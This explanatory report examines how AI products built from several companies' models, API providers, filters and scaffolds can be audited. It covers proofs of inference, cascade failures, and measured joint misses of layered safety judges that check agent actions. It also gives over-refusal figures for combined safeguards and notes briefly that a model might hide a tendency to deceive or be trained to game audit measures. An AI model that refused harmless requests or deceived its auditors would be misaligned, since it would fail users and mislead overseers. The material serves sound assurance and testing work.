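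*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential computing reduced performance on B200 GPUs by 1–3% with careful configuration and by 30–40% with standard serving software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they compared runs on the same machine with the protection on and off.

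The customer then has to trust the chip makers instead of the API provider, which includes trusting their signing keys, their firmware and the chips' resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing (Song, *FlashProve-Next*, 2026). NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its guarantee for the H100, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. This exclusion matters because the API provider under suspicion may have physical access to the machines. Song adds that this protection does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so it would not cover the Claude requests that Anthropic answers on TPUs.

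### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the customer does not have to trust the hardware either. The API provider first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short value that fixes them and can keep them secret. It can then prove that these weights produce a particular answer to a particular prompt. The proof expresses the computation as equations between polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws each point from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false equation has almost no chance of passing.

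Ordinary rounding does not fit into these equations, so Solberg first converts the model to exact integer arithmetic, which changes the model slightly. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two Qwen3 models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school maths stayed within two points. An API provider would have to serve the integer version, and the developer's evaluations of the original would apply to it only approximately.

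Solberg's program took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, and cost about 6.4 cents. Across the experiments, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Solberg's program is still much faster than zkLLM, a 2024 system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured at 388 seconds on a model with only seven billion weights. The same paper proposes a much faster check of sampled activations, but this check relies on the assumption that different models' activations are distinguishable.

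Sable's proofs are large, at about 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to check on one processor core. They also leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a closed model. Solberg therefore intends the current version for auditors of open models.

Anthropic's FlashProve, published in November 2026, hides the weights and works on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg reports that FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100, or one 1,024-token window about every nine seconds. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal service takes to process the same text.

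By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one after the window. An optional policy checks every token of a stored answer, but less strictly. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, adds that it does not check random sampling and would accept an answer that the provider cut short.

These costs matter less if the customer asks for only a few proofs. Suppose the furniture shop has 10,000 conversations a month and asks for proofs of 100, chosen at random after it receives the answers. At 6.4 cents each, the proofs would cost $6.40. If the API provider had used another model for 10% of conversations, the chance that the sample included none of them would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The provider would have to keep the records it needs to prove any answer, and the shop would have to treat a missing proof as a failure.

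Song's FlashProve-Next applies random checks within a single answer. The provider serves the model in its normal arithmetic, so no integer version is needed, and proves only a random sample of the steps, allowing for honest rounding errors. The default settings let a provider skip just under half of the computation. Lowering that share to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The system is at an early stage, and a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

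If a model's weights are published, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment and check that it matches the named model. If the weights are secret, a proof shows that the API provider used the committed model, but only someone with access to the weights can confirm that this is the model the developer evaluated.

### Prompts, filters and the use of the product

A model with the correct weights can still receive the wrong input. The broken Kimi K2 set-up was running Moonshot's weights on genuine vLLM software, and hardware attestation would have confirmed this without revealing the fault. A hash of the weights also can't show whether the furniture shop's system prompt reached the model or whether the output filter was on.

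Song's design covers more of the request than the other proof systems here. The API provider commits to its hidden prompts, chat template, number formats, and sampling and stopping rules, as well as the weights. A one-time random number from the customer prevents the provider from reusing an old answer. Customers could see when the commitment changed but could not read the hidden prompts. The design does not check whether results from outside tools are true, and a filter that is itself a model would need its own commitment.

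To cover the whole furniture chatbot, several parties would have to attest to their own parts:

| Part | Who would attest | What the evidence would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Deployer and API provider, each for its own text | The model received these exact texts in this order |
| Template and sampling settings | API provider | The software applied the intended versions to this request |
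| Retrieved documents | Deployer | Which version of the returns policy the request contained |
| Output filter | Whoever runs it | Which filter and settings checked the answer, and that the customer saw only what passed |
| Tool calls | Deployer | What the shop's software did and what result it sent back |

All of this evidence would need to carry the same request identifier, or each company could prove something about a different conversation. Most deployers have much less evidence today. noze describes logs as the level of proof available in production, and Amazon Bedrock does not record requests and answers unless the customer turns logging on. Anyone relying on a log also has to trust the company that keeps it.

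Even complete attestation would show only that the components are the ones stated. A hash can prove that nobody has changed a system prompt since an auditor approved it, but the auditor still has to read the prompt and judge it. Someone also has to judge whether the use is suitable. In the pharmacy example, every attestation could be valid while the chatbot told a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen. Attestation would still have helped the pharmacy, because the hash of the weights would have changed on the day of the silent update even though the model's name did not.

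## Why can parts that pass their own tests fail together, and how is that tested?

A product can fail even if every company proves that it ran the component it promised. Each company tests its component on the inputs it expects, but in the finished product the inputs come from other companies' components and may be different. Two safeguards can also miss the same problems, and then the second adds less protection than you would expect from its own test score.

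### The cascade

Neumann and Singh look at the cascade, their term for the combined effect of interacting components, from two sides. The *component cascade* is how effects build up as data passes from one component to the next. The *stakeholder cascade* is how different organisations shape the result through the components they control, usually without any of them seeing the whole. Neumann and Singh also distinguish five kinds of transformation that a component can perform. The furniture chatbot could contain all five:

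| Transformation | What it does | In the furniture chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentative | Adds information or abilities | Retrieval attaches the returns policy |
| Behavioural | Changes how the model processes its input | The system prompt asks for a friendly tone |
| End-user contextual | Adds information about this user | The software adds the customer's earlier conversations |
| Restrictive | Removes or blocks content | The output filter blocks abusive language |
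| Presentational | Changes the format | The chat window shows two sentences and hides the rest behind a "more" button |

Suppose a customer asks about returning a clearance sofa. The shop accepts returns within 30 days, except for clearance items. Retrieval finds the right policy, and the model answers correctly in three sentences, with the exception in the last one. The filter finds nothing abusive. But the chat window shows only the first two sentences. Every component has done what its own tests require, yet the customer wrongly concludes that the sofa can be returned.

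Neumann and Singh give the example of a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside classification service labels this a crisis. The model writes a response suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress.

They argue that the two usual kinds of audit would struggle with such cases. Model audits mostly use benchmarks under controlled conditions, and when they examine a filter or a system prompt, they usually leave everything else unchanged. Application audits test the finished product but tend not to examine how it works inside, so they may record a bad outcome without revealing the cause. They may also miss combinations that arise only when the product connects to systems its developers did not anticipate.

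The paper is a position paper with no measurements, so it does not show how often cascades cause failures or how serious those failures are. Other researchers have measured some of the interactions it describes.

### Experiments on combined changes

*Position is Power* tested whether a model behaves differently when it learns about the user from the system prompt instead of from the user. The researchers told six commercial models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists or Buddhists, and asked the models to describe all 50 groups. A classifier scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1. For each group described, the researchers measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores as the user's group varied.

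The average gap was larger with the system prompt for five of the six models, by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 0.062 for the smaller Gemini model. GPT-4o-mini showed almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who help maintain inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but gave a neutral description when the user said the same thing in a message.

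Part of the effect may come from wording rather than position, however, because the system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. Either way, a deployer that adds a line about its audience can change what the model writes about other groups, and a test of the model without that line would not reveal the change.

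Quantisation can weaken a model's safety training while leaving its ordinary answers intact. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 compressed versions of six models with the least compressed version of each. In nine of the 45, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. An API provider that checked only quality could have approved all nine. Knowing the number of bits would not have helped much either, because refusal rates changed by less than 3 points with Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format, but by as much as 57 points with AWQ, another 4-bit method. The models had at most about 7 billion weights, so larger commercial models may be less fragile.

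Averaging across models can hide how quantization changes each one. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), a group of small models refused an average of 18.6% of harmless requests at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but one model's rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and another's fell by 15.2. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites several earlier audits in which the direction of the effect also depended on the model and the method.

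The software around a model can matter as much as the model's precision. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three kinds of *scaffold*, software that calls a model several times to complete one task. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average score by only 0.8 points. The third lowered it by 7.3 points. This scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and combines the answers.

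Much of the cause was at an interface inside the scaffold. Most of the benchmark questions were multiple-choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 had recognisable options before the split, but after it, at most five of the prompts for any one part still did.

Some of the loss may therefore come from the test rather than from less safe behaviour. When Gringras gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, the scores differed by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks, partly because the two forms needed different scoring methods. Still, a model's score without a scaffold did not predict its score with one. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average change across models was 0.4 points.

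### Safeguards with shared blind spots

Companies often add several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that if ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times. That probability is so low mainly because the calculation assumes the failures are independent.

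Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and a filter catches 90% of harmful outputs. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the model answers 500. If the filter's misses are independent of the model's, the filter lets through 10% of those answers, so 50 (0.5% of requests) reach users. But the filter's developer probably measured the 90% on a general collection of harmful text, much of it blatant. The harmful answers this model still gives after training may be subtler. If the filter catches only 40% of them, 300 (3% of requests) reach users, six times as many. Both companies' test results were accurate, but to find the problem, somebody has to run the filter on harmful answers from this particular model.

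Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two safeguards that judge the same input. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With ρ = 0, only the product p₁p₂ remains.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured such joint misses in five safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before software carries them out. The test included 560 actions that should be blocked. Four safeguards were AI models acting as judges, and the fifth was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text.

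| Pair of safeguards | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

By the formula above, the two judges' misses had a correlation of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies did not clearly help. Yang therefore recommends choosing safeguards that work in different ways and then measuring them together.

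A company can also misjudge whether an improvement to a safeguard is worth paying for if it looks only at that safeguard's own score. Adding a pack of rules cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

The misses of rules and judges may not be nearly independent everywhere. They overlapped considerably more on a collection of risky commands from another research team. Independence is also of limited use if a safeguard is weak. The rules missed 53% of actions involving cloud systems and similar infrastructure, which they were not written to cover.

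### Comparing the API with the product

An auditor can start by sending the same requests to the model's API and to the finished product, then focus on the requests where the results differ. Suppose 400 harmful requests produce 8 bad answers through the API and 20 through the product, and 5 of the requests produce bad answers through both. Then 15 requests fail only in the product and 3 fail only through the API. If the product made no difference, those 18 should divide roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

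The auditor should also run each route more than once, to measure how much the results vary when the route stays the same. When Yang resubmitted about 100 actions to each of three judges, one at a time instead of in batches of ten, 10 to 16% of the verdicts changed.

To find which component caused a difference between the API and the product, the auditor can use *ablation*, which means removing one component at a time and repeating the test. Anthropic did this with the lines of Claude Code's system prompt.

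Ablation, which means removing one part of a system and testing it again, can make a useful safeguard look worthless. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) describes a system that checks both the requests to a small model and its answers. One of 400 harmful requests succeeded with everything switched on, and the result was the same without the output check because the input check had already stopped most of the requests. This test does not show what would happen if the input check later failed, so it is not enough to show that a company could safely drop the output check to save money. The output check also looks for made-up answers, which the 400 requests were not designed to provoke.

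### Factorial designs

To learn how two components interact, the auditor has to test them in combination. A *factorial design* runs every combination of the chosen settings. Suppose an API provider quantises a model while the deployer rewrites its system prompt. Let y₀₀ be the rate of harmful answers with neither change, y₁₀ the rate with only the quantised model, y₀₁ the rate with only the new prompt, and y₁₁ the rate with both. The interaction is

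y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀.

If the rate is 1% with neither change, 2% with either one alone and 9% with both, each change alone adds one percentage point. Adding these effects would predict 3% with both changes, so the interaction is 6 percentage points (9 − 2 − 2 + 1).

Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring a single rate, because the estimate combines four rates, each with its own error. With 100 separate requests for each combination, the standard error would be about 3.6 points, so the 6 points could easily be due to chance. With 500 requests for each, it would fall to about 1.6 points.

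In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) gave five models 1,254 harmful prompts in Arabic under four conditions: with fine-tuning to refuse such prompts, with Llama Guard 3 (a filter from Meta), with both, and with neither. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused, and the last column applies the formula. A negative number means fewer prompts were refused with both measures than their separate effects would predict.

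| Model | Neither | Filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 86.2 | 86.7 | 92.3 | 89.2 | −3.6 |
| Fanar | 74.7 | 82.2 | 90.0 | 93.7 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6 | 81.7 | 92.8 | 89.9 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.1 | 72.8 | 92.8 | 82.4 | −12.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9 | 71.5 | 92.4 | 86.9 | −7.1 |

The filter raised the refusal rate of all five models before they were fine-tuned, but lowered it for four of them afterwards. A company that tested the filter and fine-tuning separately would have had good reason to use both, but with those four models it would have got fewer refusals than with fine-tuning alone.

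Fanar's negative number is less worrying because the filter worked at least as well in proportion after fine-tuning as before. Before fine-tuning, the filter reduced the share of harmful prompts that Fanar did not refuse from 25.3% to 17.8%, a cut of about 30%. After fine-tuning, it reduced the share from 10.0% to 6.3%, a cut of 37%. The drop in percentage points was smaller because the share was already lower. An auditor should therefore decide beforehand whether to expect effects to add or to multiply.

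It is not obvious why a filter would lower a refusal rate. The automatic judge may not have recognised some of the filter's interventions as refusals. Meta does not list Arabic among the languages Llama Guard 3 supports. A response that is not a refusal may still be harmless. In a human check of 44 such responses, 25 were harmful.

Factorial designs can include more than two factors. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used eight combinations of topic, requested action and a further detail to study which parts of a harmful request determine whether an AI agent accepts it. It estimated the effect of the action by comparing requests with and without it, then averaging over the four combinations of the other two parts. This average, called a *main effect*, is easy to report but can hide opposite effects, as Gringras's average for sycophancy did.

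### Ten settings in six runs

The number of combinations doubles with every on/off setting, so ten settings make 2¹⁰ = 1,024. At 500 requests per combination, a full factorial design would take 512,000 requests. *Pairwise testing* is a much cheaper way to look for faults. It requires only that every pair of settings appears in all four combinations of on and off at least once. For ten settings, six runs are enough. In the table, the letters A to J stand for settings such as quantisation, the output filter or retrieval, with 1 for on and 0 for off:

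| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For example, A and J are both off in run 1 and both on in run 4. In run 2, A is on and J is off, and in run 5, J is on and A is off. Any other two columns also have all four combinations somewhere in the runs.

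If the product breaks whenever two settings have a particular pair of values, at least one of the six runs will contain that pair. That run can expose the fault only if it includes a request that triggers it and the settings take effect, but an API provider can silently ignore some settings. Six runs could expose a problem like the faulty Kimi K2 set-up, which mishandled almost every tool call. A fault that spoils one answer in a thousand could go undetected in all six.

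Passing all six runs does not rule out faults that need three particular values at once, because three on/off settings have eight combinations and six runs cannot contain them all. The runs also cannot measure the size of an interaction, such as the 6 points in the earlier example. Run 4 has six settings on and four off, so if it gives bad results, any of the ten might be involved. The auditor would then have to change the settings in run 4 one at a time, or run a small factorial design on the settings most likely to be responsible.

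### Is end-to-end testing enough?

A deployer could reasonably ask why it shouldn't just test the finished product. Customers use only the product, and testing it as a whole covers any interactions between its parts that occur during the test. Predictions from separate tests can also be badly wrong. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from measurements of individual safeguards that the combination would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

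This is a good argument for always testing the whole product, and such a test may be all the deployer needs to decide whether to launch. Neumann and Singh reply that the test shows the outcome but not its cause. If the furniture chatbot wrongly promises refunds in 9% of test conversations, the shop knows it has a problem, but not whether to rewrite its prompt, complain to the API provider or replace the chat window.

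Finding the cause may not settle who is at fault. In the example with rates of 9%, 2%, 2% and 1%, the API provider can truthfully say that quantisation alone adds only one percentage point, and the deployer can say the same about its new prompt. Either company could bring the rate down to 2% by reversing its own change. With the factorial design, they can see this and choose the cheaper repair, whereas a test of the finished product would have shown only the 9% rate.

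A test of the whole product also applies only to the configuration the auditor tested. If a router sends the next customer to a different API provider, or an agent selects a new tool during a task, the result may no longer hold.

### Tracing a failure across companies

To explain a past failure, an auditor has to match the companies' records, so every company needs to store the same *request identifier* and pass it on.

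Each company can also store a *configuration hash*, computed from the settings that applied to the request. If the shop's complaints began on the day the API provider's hash changed, that is a strong clue to the cause. The hash doesn't show what changed, and it doesn't cover settings that the company left out of the calculation. For details, the auditor still needs the logged prompts and answers, ideally both as each company received them and as it passed them on.

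Neumann and Singh also point to *decision provenance*, a record of how data moved through a system and which steps and decisions led to an outcome. In their workplace example, this record would show that the formal report depended on the classification service's verdict, and that the service had received messages about late nights as well as what the employee wrote. An ordinary log might contain the same events without showing which depended on which.

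Even in controlled experiments, tracing can reveal that the wrong model answered. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. For 36 of these, the only sign was a field in each response naming the model that answered. The older model handled 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 32% in another, so without that field Yang could have mistaken a difference between models for a difference between collections. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Such a field is more useful for detecting accidental substitutions than fraud.

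With good enough records, an auditor can replay a failed request and change one component at a time. For the clearance sofa, comparing two records might be enough. The API provider's log would contain all three sentences of the answer, including the exception, while the record of what the customer saw would contain only two. The shop could then fix the chat window without changing the model or the prompt.

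## How can separate audits be joined into one judgement?

The furniture shop may be able to use existing work to audit its chatbot. The developer has probably evaluated the model, the API provider may hold a security certificate, and the shop has tested its own software. But somebody still has to work out whether these results together support a conclusion about the chatbot.

### Three layers of audit

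*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) proposes three kinds of audit, revising a 2023 scheme for auditing language models. A *governance audit* examines the developer as an organisation, including its risk management and who is responsible for what. A *model audit* tests the model before other companies build on it, for example for robustness and for how easily an attacker could extract training data. An *application audit* checks whether a finished product is legal and fits the model's intended uses, then tracks its effects on users. Different firms could carry out the three audits, since reviewing a company's management and testing a model take different skills.

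The audits give effective assurance only if each uses the results of the others:

| From | To | What passes between them | For the furniture chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | Application audit | Uses that the developer intends or prohibits | Whether the developer intends the model for customer service |
| Model audit | Application audit | Known limitations of the model | A warning that the model overlooks exceptions in long documents |
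| Application audit | Model's developer | Logs of what the product did | Conversations in which the chatbot promised the wrong refund |

Governance auditors also check that the developer has a process for using the logs it gets back.

None of the three audits is aimed at a company that only serves the model. A model audit before release could not have found the faults that arose when vLLM ran Kimi K2. An application audit might have found the missing tool calls, but Mökander and colleagues think this layer usually needs only ordinary API access, which might not have revealed the cause. They considered adding layers, such as governance audits of the companies that build applications, and decided that three reasonably balanced coverage and practicality. A fourth audit, of the API provider, still seems worthwhile, because one provider's mistake can affect thousands of deployers.

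They acknowledge four limits. Qualities such as robustness are hard to measure, since it is unclear what a score of 7 out of 10 would mean, and a developer can train its model to do well on whatever measure the auditors choose. No established institutions exist to carry out the audits, and private auditors depend on the goodwill of the companies that pay them. Any fixed procedure will go out of date as AI systems become more autonomous. Some harms, such as job losses, need a political response. The scheme has also not been tried on a real product.

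### The scoping review

By late 2024, few researchers had tried AI audits that examine how components, systems and their surroundings work together. Davis and colleagues searched for such audits in a scoping review published in August 2026. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, they had 2,791 documents, of which they kept 58. Of these, 38 proposed or conceptualised an audit approach and 20 applied one.

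The review groups the places where integration can fail into three sites:

- *Inter-component* sites lie between parts of one AI system. An auditor might check whether an API introduces formatting errors into patients' records on their way to a diagnostic model.
- *System-environment* sites lie between an AI system and the people or organisation around it, for example where doctors use its recommendations to decide who needs treatment first.
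- *Multi-system* sites lie between AI systems, as when a commercial language model summarises patients' records and another model predicts their risks from the summaries.

The review also counts general-purpose models built into someone else's application as multi-system sites, where the audits were weakest. These audits usually assessed the upstream model's risks and the downstream product's risks separately, and developers and deployers rarely worked together to trace the whole chain. In an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, the company's dependence on outside suppliers of data and models limited what it and its auditors could examine.

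The audits in the 58 documents assessed 33 different qualities, most often technical performance (40 documents). Only three qualities were specific to integration. Compatibility (whether the connections between parts work properly) appeared in six documents. Completeness (whether each part of a process has everything it needs) appeared in five, and never at a multi-system site. Oversight (who has the authority to make decisions) appeared in four.

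These percentages probably understate what companies do. In November 2024, Davis and colleagues searched mostly academic databases for the word "audit" close to terms such as "machine learning", and they left out ISO and IEEE standards. Their results therefore describe published research of two years ago, and their searches could have missed a company that tested its interfaces thoroughly but called this quality control.

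### Service-organisation reports

Accountants have long had a similar problem. When a company outsources its payroll, its auditor needs to know whether the payroll firm's figures are reliable, but the payroll firm cannot admit a separate auditor for every customer. Instead, it commissions one report for all its customers and their auditors to use. In the United States these are called SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports. SOC 1 covers controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, and SOC 2 covers security and, if the firm chooses, related matters such as privacy. The AICPA, the American accountants' body that writes the SOC 2 criteria, has proposed updating them and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

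ISAE 3402 is the international counterpart of SOC 1, and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022) reproduces it in full. The auditor examines *controls*, which are procedures meant to prevent or catch a problem, such as requiring a second engineer to approve every change. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period.

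The standard has two ways of dealing with a supplier's subcontractors. Under the *carve-out method*, the report describes what the subcontractor does but excludes the subcontractor's controls. The report still covers how the supplier monitors the subcontractor, which may only mean reading the subcontractor's own report. Under the *inclusive method*, the auditor also examines the subcontractor's controls. This is generally feasible only if the two companies are related or their contract provides for it.

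A supplier may also rely on its customers to do certain things, which the standard calls *complementary user entity controls*. The supplier must list the necessary ones. Its auditor must state that the audit did not evaluate them and that the supplier's controls can achieve their aims only if the customers' controls work too. An API provider might list three controls for the furniture shop: requesting a fixed model version, rejecting endpoints that ignore the shop's settings, and reading the change notices.

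Such a list would be valuable because it turns an unstated expectation into something the shop can check. Carve-outs are riskier. Suppose the shop's auditor carves out the API provider, the API provider's auditor carves out the developer, and the developer's report leaves testing of the finished product to customers. Each report could be accurate even though nobody had tested any refund conversations. A reader has to collect all the reports and check that everything one excludes is in the scope of another.

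SOC reports also provide little evidence about behaviour. An auditor can confirm that two engineers approved every change to a chat template and still not know whether the template is correct. The Anthropic change that repeatedly deleted Claude's reasoning had passed human and automated code review, so an auditor might have recorded those controls as working.

Security Boulevard's opinion piece *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* recommends SOC-style evidence for four layers: companies that make models, companies that build products on them, businesses that use the products, and the teams that set them up. The company that serves the model is missing from this list too.

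AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents, tests behaviour as well as controls. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. An auditor reviews an agent's code, configuration and logs, and AIUC tries thousands of adversarial prompts on it, according to the accounting firm Sensiba (2026). Testing continues every quarter, according to the audit firm Schellman (2026). Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA partnered with AIUC in October 2026 on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents.

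Testing the agent itself is clearly better than checking only procedures. But AIUC launched the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents. Selling insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, since it may have to pay when a certified agent fails, but selling certificates gives it a reason to be lenient. It is too early to know which incentive is stronger.

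### Parts for an unknown car

Suppliers design many car parts without knowing which car they will go into. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of cars' electronics, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, for example that another component will cut the power within 50 milliseconds of a warning signal, and designs the part accordingly. The carmaker then has to check whether each assumption is true of the actual car. If one is false, the companies have to assess the effect and, if necessary, change the part or the car.

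A general-purpose model is also a component for an unknown product, and its developer could write down its assumptions in the same way. But a model's developer cannot list every way a prompt might change the model's behaviour, whereas the maker of a braking chip can specify fairly completely what the chip does. A model behind an API may also change after delivery, while the chip stays the same.

The car industry's *development interface agreement* is easier to apply to AI. In this document, a carmaker and a supplier record who will carry out each safety task and what evidence they will give each other. The furniture shop and its API provider could do the same for change notices, logs and complaints. A small shop has little power to negotiate with a large provider, but the provider could publish one standard agreement for all its customers. For high-risk systems in the EU, the written agreements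 under Article 25 of the AI Act will eventually serve part of the same purpose.

### Aircraft integration and the 737 MAX

Aerospace has had dedicated integration audits since the 1960s. Davis and colleagues identify three conditions that these audits meet: the auditors are independent, they follow a recognised standard, and they test for each fault at the level where it would occur, which for some faults is the whole aircraft. The 58 AI documents all met the third condition, because it was a criterion for inclusion in the review, but most of the audits had no independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

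Even these audits can fail, as they did before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds, but before the first crash most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Davis and colleagues count the inadequate review of the updated software and the pilots' lack of training among the main causes.

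An AI auditor can learn from this that when a component changes, somebody has to recheck every analysis that relied on the old version, and that assumptions about people need evidence as much as assumptions about software. If the furniture shop relies on staff to approve refunds above £200, the auditor should check that staff read the conversations before approving.

The rest of the aviation system would be harder to copy. Regulators can ground an aircraft until its maker has reviewed a change, but a deployer that rents a model often has to accept the new version when the provider retires the old one.

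### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Accountants, carmakers and aircraft engineers are all using a form of what computer scientists call *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a method for proving that a large program is correct by checking its parts separately. Each part comes with a statement of the form "if assumption A holds, this part guarantees G". A downstream assessment may rely on an upstream result only if the upstream guarantee implies the downstream assumption:

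G(upstream) ⇒ A(downstream).

For a test result, suppose the developer guarantees a failure rate of at most p for every kind of use in a set C. The deployer's assessment assumes a failure rate of at most q for every kind of use in a set D. The guarantee implies the assumption if

D ⊆ C and p ≤ q,

in other words, if the developer's result covers everything the deployer will do and is at least as good as the deployer needs.

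The words "every kind of use" matter because developers usually publish averages. Suppose 95% of a test is in English and 5% in Spanish, and the model succeeds on 99.5% of the English questions and 70% of the Spanish ones. The developer can truthfully report that it tested both languages and that the model succeeded 98% of the time. A shop with Spanish-speaking customers that relied on the 98% would greatly overestimate how well the model would work for them.

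If the guarantees do match, the auditor can add their maximum failure rates without assuming that failures are independent. Suppose retrieval fetches the wrong policy in at most 1% of conversations, and the model misreads the right policy in at most 2%. Then at most 3% of conversations go wrong for either reason. The 3% covers only the faults on the list, so it would not include the chat window that hid the last sentence of an answer about a clearance sofa.

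Two parties' assumptions can also form a loop. A developer might guarantee that its model is safe for health questions if the deployer filters the answers, while the deployer guarantees that its filter is adequate if the model refuses dangerous questions. Both guarantees could be true and dangerous answers could still reach users. To break the loop, the auditor needs at least one result for one party that does not depend on the other's behaviour, such as a test of the filter on dangerous answers written beforehand by a model.

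### A shop that opens in Spain

Suppose the furniture shop starts selling in Spain. The developer has reported that its model contradicts a returns policy in at most 1% of conversations, and the shop can accept 2%. The auditor compares the conditions:

| Condition | Developer's result | Shop's use | Gap? | What closes it, and who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Spanish | Yes | Shop tests in Spanish, with Spanish speakers marking the answers |
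| Input length | Up to 2,000 tokens | Up to 30,000 tokens | Yes | Shop tests with its real documents, or attaches less text |
| System prompt | Developer's default | Shop's own | Yes | Shop tests with its own prompt |
| Precision | 16-bit | Unknown | Possibly | API provider confirms the precision in writing, and the auditor tests the endpoint |
| Model version | March release | March release | No | API provider agrees to give notice before changing it |
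| Error rate | At most 1% | At most 2% | No | Nothing needed |

Because these differences may interact, the shop should cover all three in one set of tests, using long conversations in Spanish with its own prompt.

The test can be a manageable size. If the shop draws its test conversations at random from realistic ones and finds no errors in n of them, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 2%, it needs about 150 conversations without an error. A shop that wants to allow for one error should plan for about 240 from the start, because adding conversations only after an error appears would make the result less reliable. If the chatbot fails, testing the settings in combination can help find the reason.

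The shop has now had to measure the same thing under its own conditions, so the developer's 1% adds little. Upstream results are more valuable for questions the shop can't investigate itself, such as whether training gave the model a hidden tendency to deceive. Comparing conditions matters even more for those results, because the shop can't check them with a test of its own.

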